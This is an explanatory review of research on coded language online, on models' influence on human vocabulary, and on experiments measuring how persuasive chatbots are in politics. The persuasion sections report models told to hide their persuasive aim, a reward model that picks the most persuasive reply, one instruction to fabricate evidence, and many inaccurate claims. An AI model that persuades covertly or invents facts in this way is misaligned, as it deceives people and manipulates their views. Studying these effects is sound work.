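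A search that starts from known codes tends to miss the most inventive ones, which matter most here. The reviews also end in 2022, so developers had years to train models on text that used or explained these codes. Many of the codes also aren't meant to hide anything. The most frequent, which appears 102 times, replaces the common particle 的 (*de*) with 滴 (*dī*, "drip") because it sounds cute. The collection therefore tests whether models can read playful spellings as well as disguised meanings.

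### What the scores mean for someone filtering posts

Researchers usually score a filter by its precision and recall. Suppose that 20 posts in 100 are coded and that a filter flags 25 posts, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are coded, here 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of coded posts that the filter catches, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The F1 score combines them:

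F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This filter scores 0.67. The formula gives a low score to a filter that does well on only one of the two measures. Flagging all 100 posts would give a recall of 100% and a precision of 20%. Their average is 0.60, but the F1 would be only 0.33.

Wan and colleagues asked five models to spot whether a review contained a code, name the kinds of code in it, and guess how many stars the customer had given. The first three columns of scores below are for spotting codes. The rating error is the average squared difference between the guessed and actual number of stars, so lower is better.

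| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 on ambiguous homophones | Rating error, plain reviews | Rating error, coded reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

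Ambiguous homophones are hard to label correctly because the coded phrase also makes sense literally. A restaurant review that mentions fried chicken may well be describing the food. GPT-5-mini found all seven reviews that used codes like "newspaper eat", but its precision was 5%, so it applied the label to roughly 140 reviews to find those seven.

Coded reviews are rare in practice, which is a bigger problem for anyone running a filter. They make up about 12% of the collection, but only 0.35% of the restaurant reviews that the researchers read from end to end. Judging by its scores, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged about 4.7% of the innocent reviews. In 100,000 ordinary reviews, 350 of them coded, it would catch 280, miss 70 and flag about 4,700 innocent ones. Its precision would fall from 69% to under 6% without any change in the model. The true rate of false alarms may be lower, because about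 a fifth of the innocent reviews were included only because the search had flagged them as suspicious. But even at half that rate, about nine in ten flags would be wrong.

Whether that matters depends on what the filter is for. A company that deleted every flagged review would anger thousands of customers to silence a few hundred. A censor who doesn't mind deleting innocent posts could accept the same errors. The model could also select reviews for human moderators, whom Chinese platforms still employ, so that they read 5,000 reviews instead of 100,000.

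A model may be able to identify unhappy customers without decoding the coded language in their reviews. When the researchers blanked out the coded passages, GPT-5-mini's rating error was 0.65, slightly lower than with the codes visible, so it must have been inferring the customer's mood from the rest of the review. DeepSeek's error rose from 0.80 to 1.16, which suggests that it had been using information from the codes.

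All five models are now out of date, but newer ones still make many mistakes. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three on 800 reviews from the same collection, about half of them coded. Without a description of how codes work, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified 72% correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 58% and DeepSeek V4 55%. Answering "not coded" every time would have scored 51%. The prompts and the mix of reviews differed from the earlier test, so these figures can't show whether models have got better or worse. DeepSeek's result does show that a model from a Chinese developer can still do badly on Chinese codes.

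### Disguised spellings and dog whistles

People also change their spelling to get past automatic filters on social media, a habit known as algospeak. They may swap letters for symbols, or write a word backwards next to an arrow showing that it should be reversed. Some codes combine several tricks. For example, "161" stands for Anti-Fascist Action, which is abbreviated to AFA, because A and F are the first and sixth letters of the alphabet.

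Individual codes come and go, but the ways of making them seem to last much longer. Firoozfar and colleagues grouped these into 11 main mechanisms, such as substituting sounds, compressing words and borrowing from other languages. When they added this list to the prompt, accuracy on the Chinese reviews rose to 81% for Sonnet 4.6, 70% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for DeepSeek V4. Even a list that other researchers had drawn up in 2014 from Chinese nicknames for people and organisations improved all three models' accuracy on the Chinese reviews, by between 1 and 7 points, but it reduced accuracy on English posts.

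The same study compared language models with older software on 2,000 English posts from TikTok and Bluesky. The best older program, which learned from labelled examples, got 68% right on posts collected with different search words from those in its training examples. The language models got about 80% right without the list and 83–84% with it. When people switch to new code words, language models can often work them out, but a program that has learned particular words can't.

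Unlike a disguised spelling, a dog whistle looks like ordinary language, but it has one meaning for the general public and another for insiders. According to *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024), American politicians turned to dog whistles in the civil rights era, when open racism was becoming less acceptable and they wanted to be able to deny what they meant. "Cosmopolitan" can name a cocktail or insult people the speaker considers rootless and disloyal. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) reports that a commercial toxicity filter consistently rated such terms far less toxic than open slurs.

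Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, tried to find dog whistles that no one had yet listed. Their system, built on small models of the time, tended to find well-known ones such as "illegal aliens". It missed "jogger", an ordinary word that racists began using as a dog whistle in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who had been out running. Sasse and colleagues also warn that a tool for detecting coded language could expose the codes that activists and vulnerable groups use to protect themselves.

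A good disguise can also confuse the intended reader. One reviewer in the Chinese collection wrote that the ginger was like ginseng, using emojis that read aloud as "elephant human apply one sheep get ginger". Even the researchers found it hard to work out. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found a similar trade-off using language models in place of readers. Heavier disguise made messages harder to detect but usually also harder to understand. Readers can understand a code once it becomes popular, but the censor can learn it too.

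### Who gains when the model can read the conversation

People invent a code, the filter's owner discovers it and updates the model, and people invent another. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, so people can use a new code for a while before the filter catches it. But the owner can also show the model some recent posts instead of retraining it.

de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, measured how much this helps. They took in-group words from two extremist forums, one for misogynists who call themselves incels and one for white supremacists, and asked Llama 3.3 70B to define them. Specialists in the groups' language graded the answers. When the model saw only the incel word and an explanation of what in-group language is, 44.7% of its definitions were correct. With fuller instructions and ten posts containing the word, 90.3% were. The instructions named the forum and its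 ideology, so the posts don't deserve all the credit, but adding them to the same instructions still made a large difference.

On the white supremacist forum, the figure with ten posts was only 73.5%. Its members use many acronyms and symbols, and even many ordinary examples may not reveal what an acronym stands for. Context can also mislead. The term "apache" refers to a transphobic joke, but all ten posts happened to be about actual helicopters.

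A new code can therefore lose much of its protection once the censor can collect a handful of examples. This favours whoever has access to the most conversation. A large platform, or a government with access to one, can show the model the whole thread, including the replies, and the same person's earlier posts. An outside researcher may see only one post, and a small group in a private chat may leave nothing for anyone to collect. It is still hard for a model to use events that never appear in the text, such as the protest that gave a blank sheet of paper its meaning, unless someone describes them to it.

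Innocent users could also benefit, because context can show that a cosmopolitan really was a drink, but this doesn't happen automatically. When de Kock and colleagues had a model decide whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language, adding example posts increased recall but lowered precision. They suspect that telling the model where the posts came from made it more likely to label any word in them suspicious.

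### Models are changing the language too

Some people change their language to evade models, but others may be picking up the models' habits. The effect is easier to find in writing, because people paste in chatbot output. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models kept the core content but made the writing simpler and more uniform. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) found that research abstracts written since the arrival of language models carry weaker traces of the writers' native languages. If writing keeps becoming more like model output, it should be easier for models to predict, and an unusual code may stand out more.

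Models can change what people argue as well as how they phrase it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them, chosen at random, had access to a chatbot. Those who relied on it heavily produced nearly 70% more essays that took no side. But people chose how heavily to use it, and those with no strong opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

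A second comparison avoids that problem. The researchers had models revise 86 student essays from 2021 using the expert feedback the students had received. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models changed the meaning. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Anthropic's Claude Haiku rewrote this as a claim that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

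Speech is a better test than writing of whether people have absorbed a model's habits, because nobody can paste a word into an unscripted conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), which they have since extended with data up to April 2026. They identified words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve". For each one, they combined the frequencies of other words, which ChatGPT doesn't favour, so that the blend matched the word's ups and downs before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used the blend to estimate how often people would have said the word after that date without ChatGPT.

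Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and the rise was clear for 13 of them. The researchers also ran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates and found no such rise.

They backed this up with an experiment on 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used, for example, "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The experiment shows that a chatbot can pass on a word, but it measured the effect only minutes later, and people pick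 up words from human partners in much the same way.

A smaller study had more mixed results. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22 million words of podcast conversation from before and after 2022. The 20 words they associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed in frequency. But the rise in "delve" was not statistically significant, "realm" became rarer, and "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI. Some of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the model may have sped up a trend that people started. Together, the two studies are good evidence that ChatGPT has affected the vocabulary of English-speaking podcasters, but they don't test whether it has changed grammar, politeness or how people take turns.

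In *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Ada Palmer argue that models are trained on writing and scripted dialogue, with very little ordinary talk, and that people may start to speak in the same polished and unnatural way. They also worry that giving orders to chatbots will make people curt with one another. This is a forecast, and the history of "delve" suggests that people may resist. Its use peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell as more people came to know the word as a sign of machine writing. In the latest months that Yakura and colleagues analysed, its use was 15% lower in science podcasts and 30% lower in business podcasts than they estimated it would have been without ChatGPT. OpenAI's newer models also use it much less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed popular, perhaps because fewer listeners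 associate them with chatbots.

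## The British experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports the largest study of whether language models can change people's opinions and what makes some models more persuasive than others. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 19 models argued for 707 political positions. They then checked 466,769 of the models' claims for accuracy. The researchers came from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They released the results in July 2025 and published them in *Science* later that year.

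The study had 42,357 different participants. The figure usually given, 76,977, counts people once for each experiment they joined.

### What a participant did

The researchers recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each session went like this:

1. The participant saw a randomly chosen position, such as that Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result.
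2. They rated from 0 to 100 how far they supported it, whether it was a bad idea and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the "bad idea" rating and combined the three into one score. The participant also explained their view in writing.
3. They exchanged messages with a language model for at least two turns and at most ten. The researchers had told the model to win the participant over to the position and not to reveal that aim.
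4. They answered the same three questions again.

The control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics, such as dogs or working from home, though some in the first experiment read a short text instead. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points relative to this group, after adjusting for each person's starting position.

### Gains in points and in percentages

The researchers varied five things that someone building a persuasive chatbot could control: whether it holds a conversation, how large the model is, whether it has extra training in persuasion, what instructions it gets and what information it has about the person.

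| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of a fixed message (GPT-4.5) | 6.9 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Ten times as much computation in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Reward model added to Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 3.0 | 51% |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
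| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

According to the study's abstract, post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. The gains were closer in absolute terms, at 3.0 and 2.3 points. The 51% gain was for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download from Meta, and it is large partly because the model started from a low level. Even after post-training, its effect was 9.0 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without any help from the researchers.

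The fixed message was a 200-word argument for the same position, written by the same model that held the conversations. GPT-4o's message moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. In a conversation, a model can answer a person's own objections, but it also says much more than 200 words. The experiments don't separate these two advantages.

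### Larger models

To measure the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues gave a range of open models the same training in conversation, so that the models differed mainly in how much computation was used to build them. The smallest, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, shifted people's views by 1.2 points, which may have been chance. Llama 3.1 405B, built with about 5,000 times as much computation, shifted them by 8.7 points. Across the models, each tenfold increase in computation added about 1.8 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 2.3.

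When the commercial models were included, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.6-point increase in persuasion. But among the commercial models alone, size had no clear effect. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 took about twelve times as much computation to train as GPT-4o, yet it moved people by 9.1 points, while the newer version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. The researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, but only OpenAI knows what it changed. If the researchers are right, a company can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive while working on something else.

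All these models are now old. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, which pitted AI against debaters, included newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the AI's effect was about 13 to 14 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had reached 15.4 points when given the same kind of instruction to use facts. The issues and participants differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that persuasiveness has risen as steeply as models' abilities in mathematics or programming.

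### How the reward model picks a reply

The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was to have the Llama models imitate about 9,000 conversations in which people had shifted their opinions more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. This increased persuasion by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The other was a reward model, which worked as follows:

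1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with the participants' ratings before and after.
2. They cut each conversation into partial versions, one ending after the first turn, one after the second, and so on.
3. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also had to predict other things, such as the person's next message, which made it less likely to latch on to accidental patterns in the data.
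4. In new conversations, each time the participant sent a message, the chatbot wrote 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment).
5. The reward model scored all of them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The participant sees whichever of the 12 possible replies scores highest, given the conversation so far.

Developers usually use reward models to retrain a chatbot, but here the chatbot stayed the same and the gain came entirely from choosing among its replies. That limits how large the gain can be. Suppose the persuasiveness of the possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ and has a correlation of ρ with the reward model's scores. The top-scoring reply out of 12 will then be more persuasive than a randomly chosen one by about 1.6 × ρ × σ on average. With 20 replies, the multiplier rises only to about 1.9. If the replies are all equally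 persuasive, or the scores are unrelated to persuasiveness, choosing the top-scoring reply achieves nothing.

The reward model added 2.3 points to the two Llama models together but only 0.6 to the commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models write replies that resemble one another, which leaves the reward model less to choose from.

The result for Llama 3.1 8B worried the researchers because a model that small can run on a laptop, beyond any company's control. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Llama 3.1 8B did match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model chose among its drafts. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, a large proprietary model,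 which the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to build the reward model from an open model, which the experiments didn't test, and would need a comparable record of conversations to train it on.

### Instructions to the model

In most of the persuasive conversations, the model also received one of eight instructions, chosen at random. Seven described a way of persuading people, and the eighth, plain instruction said only to be as persuasive as possible. The effects in this table are averages over all three experiments, while the counts of checkable factual claims come from the third.

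| Instruction | Effect compared with the plain instruction, in points | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Give facts and evidence | +2.3 | 21.8 |
| Mix the other strategies freely | +1.4 | 12.4 |
| Argue like a professional debater | +1.3 | 12.8 |
| Show that other people agree | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| Tell stories | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Plain instruction | – | 4.3 |
| Appeal to the person's moral values | −0.8 | 2.1 |
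| Listen first, then argue | −1.5 | 2.4 |

The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, although a later study found that such an instruction helps only some models. The instruction to listen first worked worst. Campaigners call this technique deep canvassing and use it on people's doorsteps, where people may welcome sympathy from a stranger more than they would from a chatbot. Listening also uses up turns, so a model that spends half of a seven-turn conversation asking questions has little time left to argue. Hackenburg and colleagues say their results show only that these techniques worked less well when these models used them, not that the techniques are weak in general.

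### Knowing who the person is

The consultancy Cambridge Analytica became notorious for claims that it had swayed the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election by matching messages to voters' profiles. The British experiments tested a modern version of this method. In the first, the researchers gave some models the participant's starting score and written explanation. In the later ones, the information could also include the participant's age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge and trust in AI, as well as how confident they were and how much the issue mattered to them. The researchers also used this information to train some of the models and the reward model.

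Personalisation added 0.4 points on average, with an interval of 0.2 to 0.6, and no method added as much as one point. This is probably because people respond to arguments in fairly similar ways. If the best argument for a Labour voter is usually also the best for a Conservative, knowing how someone votes doesn't help much.

Models without the profile could still read and respond to what the person typed, so the experiments measured only how much it helped to know about someone before the conversation. A short questionnaire also provides much less information than an assistant could learn from months of someone's private messages.

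### Why facts seem to work

The researchers attribute the models' persuasiveness to the amount of information they pack into a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable factual claims in each conversation, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness that the researchers could explain. Participants' own reports of how much they had learned showed a similar pattern.

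However, the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. A model told to use evidence also explains things more clearly and addresses common misconceptions, and either could account for some of its persuasiveness. The correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but its uncertainty interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were only eight instructions to compare. The type of information seems to matter too. Models told to show that other people agreed made nearly three times as many claims as models given the plain instruction, but were no more persuasive.

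The number of claims explains less of the reward model's effect than the researchers suggest. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added to their persuasiveness. Most of the gain must have come from something else the reward model had learned to recognise in a persuasive reply, which the study doesn't identify.

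The 2026 experiments provide better evidence that quantity matters. The AI lost its lead over practised debaters once it had to write at human length and speed. Before the limits, its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the limits made it 4.2 points less persuasive, even though its conversations went on for as many turns as before. This supports the idea that saying more persuades more, but it doesn't prove that the facts are the reason, because a shorter reply has less room for everything else too.

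### The cost in accuracy

A second model, which could search the web, scored each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The researchers counted scores above 50 as accurate, which is lenient, and 81% of the claims passed. The share fell when the researchers told models to use facts and evidence. In this table of results from the third experiment, the first number in each pair is for the other seven instructions and the second is for the instruction to use facts.

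| Model | Claims per conversation | Share accurate | Persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

By these figures, the number of inaccurate claims in a conversation with the newer GPT-4o rose from about two to about ten. The instruction in effect called for "high-quality" evidence, including specific studies and expert opinions, and did not mention making things up.

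The same pattern appeared elsewhere. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate than the older one, and adding the reward model to the Llama models cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. But among the open models with the same conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

The false claims do not seem to explain the persuasion. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth, its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

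However, a comparison across all the conditions of the third experiment is consistent with this. Each extra accurate claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and each extra inaccurate claim with almost none. Grok-3 made the most claims, and its claims were the least accurate, but it was far from the most persuasive. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to produce two dozen facts in nine minutes runs out of accurate ones and continues with inaccurate ones.

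The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined every method. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each conversation would be from its combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation, then selected the top 500. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and people who were initially opposed by 26.1. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation.

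### How much of the effect lasted

A month after the first experiment, the researchers asked participants for their views again. Among those who had talked to GPT-4o, the effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, so 36% of it remained. In a second set of conversations, on a wider range of issues, 42% remained. In the 2026 experiments, about 15% remained after five to ten months. The models and issues differed, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the effect keeps fading after the first month.

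The fixed message's effect lasted better, falling from 6.1 points to 3.0 after a month. By then, a conversation had almost no advantage over 200 words of text. Fewer people had read the message, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.5 points. Even so, a campaign trying to influence a vote some weeks away might do as well with a leaflet. The follow-up covered only ordinary GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether the extra persuasion from a reward model lasts any longer.

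### What this means for the idea of hidden rules

Personal information did not help the models much, and techniques taken from psychology did not persuade people better than simply presenting evidence. You would expect both to happen if the models persuaded people by exploiting hidden rules of psychology. They seem to have succeeded more by drawing on wide knowledge and supplying one statistic after another.

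The unwritten rules are still relevant. A fact persuades only if it answers the doubt the person has just expressed, and a model has to understand the doubt to find the fact. The most persuasive models also broke Grice's maxims of quantity and quality. People trust speakers to follow these maxims, which may be why so many dubious figures went unchallenged. Whatever the reward model learned beyond adding claims accounted for about two points on a hundred-point scale, and it could well include rules of the kind Harari has in mind, learned from people's reactions without anyone writing them down.

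Nor does reliance on facts make the influence fair, since the models were hiding their purpose and some of the facts were wrong.

### Paid attention and survey answers

The participants were not representative of the British population, but weighting the results by age, sex and education hardly changed the findings on model size. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after the researchers had assigned them to a group, and counting them all as unpersuaded also made little difference.

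The setting is a more serious limitation. As in most persuasion experiments, the researchers paid people to take part, and nobody argued the other side. Participants could leave after two turns without losing money, and the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes, so many must have found it interesting, but they had already sat down to do a survey. The researchers think that getting people to engage is perhaps the biggest obstacle to using such chatbots in practice, because long conversations full of information persuade people, but most people avoid having them about politics.

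Participants also rated their views on a scale minutes after a model had argued for one side, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and given the answer they thought was wanted. This is a less likely explanation for the change that remained a month later, and the 2026 experiments also found effects on behaviour. In those experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI was more than three times as effective at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, though the donors had agreed to have the conversation.

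## Chatbots compared with campaign advertisements and tested in elections

According to *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026), American federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent more than $5 billion on television and radio advertising in the 2024 election cycle, and $1.3 billion on digital ads with Meta and Google. A campaign considering moving some of that money to chatbots would want to know whether chatbots change more minds than advertisements, and how much it costs to get a voter to talk to one. The British experiments on 19 models didn't measure either, because they compared chatbots with one another and with text from the same models.

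### Four chatbots and a campaign video

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared chatbots with a video. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 people through Prolific and assigned each one of two issues. The issues were whether immigrants in the United States illegally should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge local residents, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

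On immigration, some people watched an unrelated video, some spent 30 to 60 seconds watching a person argue for the policy, and the rest chatted with one of four models that argued for it. On the minimum wage, the models argued against the increase. The researchers then compared the percentage of each group that agreed with the position the models argued for.

The models raised support on immigration by 20.3 points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points, but a technical fault meant participants saw a blank page instead of the video. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which a campaign advertisement had shifted opinion by 9.7 points. After adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants, they estimated the advertisement's effect at 5.9 points.

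In November 2025 they tested newer models on another 6,157 people, without a video. This time the model always argued against the participant's existing view.

| Persuader | Immigration, August | Minimum wage, August | Newer model | Both issues, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 15.6 |
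| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 11.8 |
| Human video | 13.5 | 5.9 (borrowed) | – | – |

Anthropic's Claude came first each time, and xAI's Grok came last or nearly last. The November averages are imprecise because the effects varied widely between issues and sides. Claude's could be anywhere from about 9 to 29 points. The estimates for the minimum wage alone were much more precise, and there Claude still led with 16.7 points while Grok trailed with 10.7. The developers have since replaced all these models.

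Every model did better when arguing for the two policies than against them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opponents by 26.2 points and supporters by only 11.8. The models may be better at making left-wing arguments, since both policies are broadly left-wing, or opponents may have been easier to move. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Seven turns against sixty seconds

The median conversation lasted seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words. A narrator speaking at 150 words a minute says 75 to 150 words in a video lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbots therefore used several times as many words, and they could also answer objections.

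The earlier experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that this matters. In those experiments, older Claude models, which typically wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation, were no more persuasive than videos. One experiment used a three-minute video of a teacher talking about gifted students who couldn't afford college because of their immigration status. The video moved people by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot moved them by 0.36.

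Chen, Kalla and Le attribute the change since then to more capable models, but that may be only part of the explanation. The newer chatbots also wrote more than twice as much and had different instructions. The older models had been told to listen, show understanding and build rapport, an instruction similar to the one that worked worst in Britain.

A campaign might not care about the reason, since holding someone's attention for several minutes is an advantage if people allow it. But comparing chatbots with advertisements can't show that AI argues better than people do. The contests Hackenburg and colleagues ran between AI and debaters are better evidence for that, because both sides held conversations.

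The minimum wage result is even weaker. The adjustment nearly doubled the chatbots' lead over the borrowed advertisement, from 3.9 points to 7.7, although the researchers describe the differences between the two groups as small. It corrects only for the ten characteristics that both surveys measured.

Chen, Kalla and Le measured people's views only immediately afterwards. In the earlier experiment with the teacher, support for the tuition policy rose by about 13 points with either persuader, but only about 5 points of that increase remained after five weeks. In Britain, conversations lost nearly all of their advantage over a fixed message within a month. If the same happened here, a chatbot's advantage over a video might be gone by election day.

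### An instruction that helps one model and hurts another

In both studies, the researchers tested every model with two instructions, randomly choosing one for each participant's conversation. One simply told the model to persuade. The other, taken from the British researchers, told it to use facts and evidence, and had added 2.3 points in their experiments. In these two studies it made no difference on average, because its effect varied by model.

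| Model | Plain instruction | Facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4, August | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4, November | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude and Grok improved each time, but chance could explain such small gains. OpenAI's models got clearly worse in both studies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction was the most persuasive combination in the table, so testing it only with the "best" instruction would have badly underestimated how persuasive it can be.

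To find out why, the researchers had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. GPT-5 with the plain instruction stood out for urging people to do something, such as sign a petition or call their state representative. Conversations with more of these appeals showed larger changes of opinion, whereas citing sources and numbers was almost unrelated to persuasion. However, a chatbot is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who already seems convinced, so the appeals may be a result of persuasion as much as a cause. The finding about sources is still some evidence against the theory that chatbots persuade mainly by presenting many facts.

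### Conversations before real elections

People tend to have firmer opinions about who should be president than about college tuition for immigrants. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles each chatted with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates. According to a summary of the study, the conversations lasted three to five rounds, and a fourth experiment tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

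In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on people who favoured the other candidate were around 10 points. The chatbots may have had little to add in the United States because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nine years. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

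The models persuaded mostly with facts and evidence, and they became less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use any. Some of their claims were wrong, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more of these errors. In a commentary that Nature Asia (2025) quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this difference to imbalances in what the models "know".

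The study's abstract describes the effects as larger than those usually observed from video advertisements. But the advertising figures came from earlier studies with different participants and settings, which Chen, Kalla and Le regard as a weakness. The participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have put them on their guard but also means they had agreed to listen.

### What campaigns achieve outside a survey

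Voters outside a study usually haven't made such an agreement. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, phone calls, mail and other campaign contact in American general elections. Their best estimate was that this contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose. By a general election, most voters know which party they support and have already heard the main arguments from both sides. Campaigns do better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

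Even voters who watch an advertisement barely change their minds about a well-known candidate. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck combined 59 experiments on political advertisements and found that watching one changed how favourably people viewed a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small regardless of the message, the sender or the viewer. The video in the immigration experiment was therefore unusually effective by the standards of campaign advertising, probably because fewer people had fixed views on the policy it concerned.

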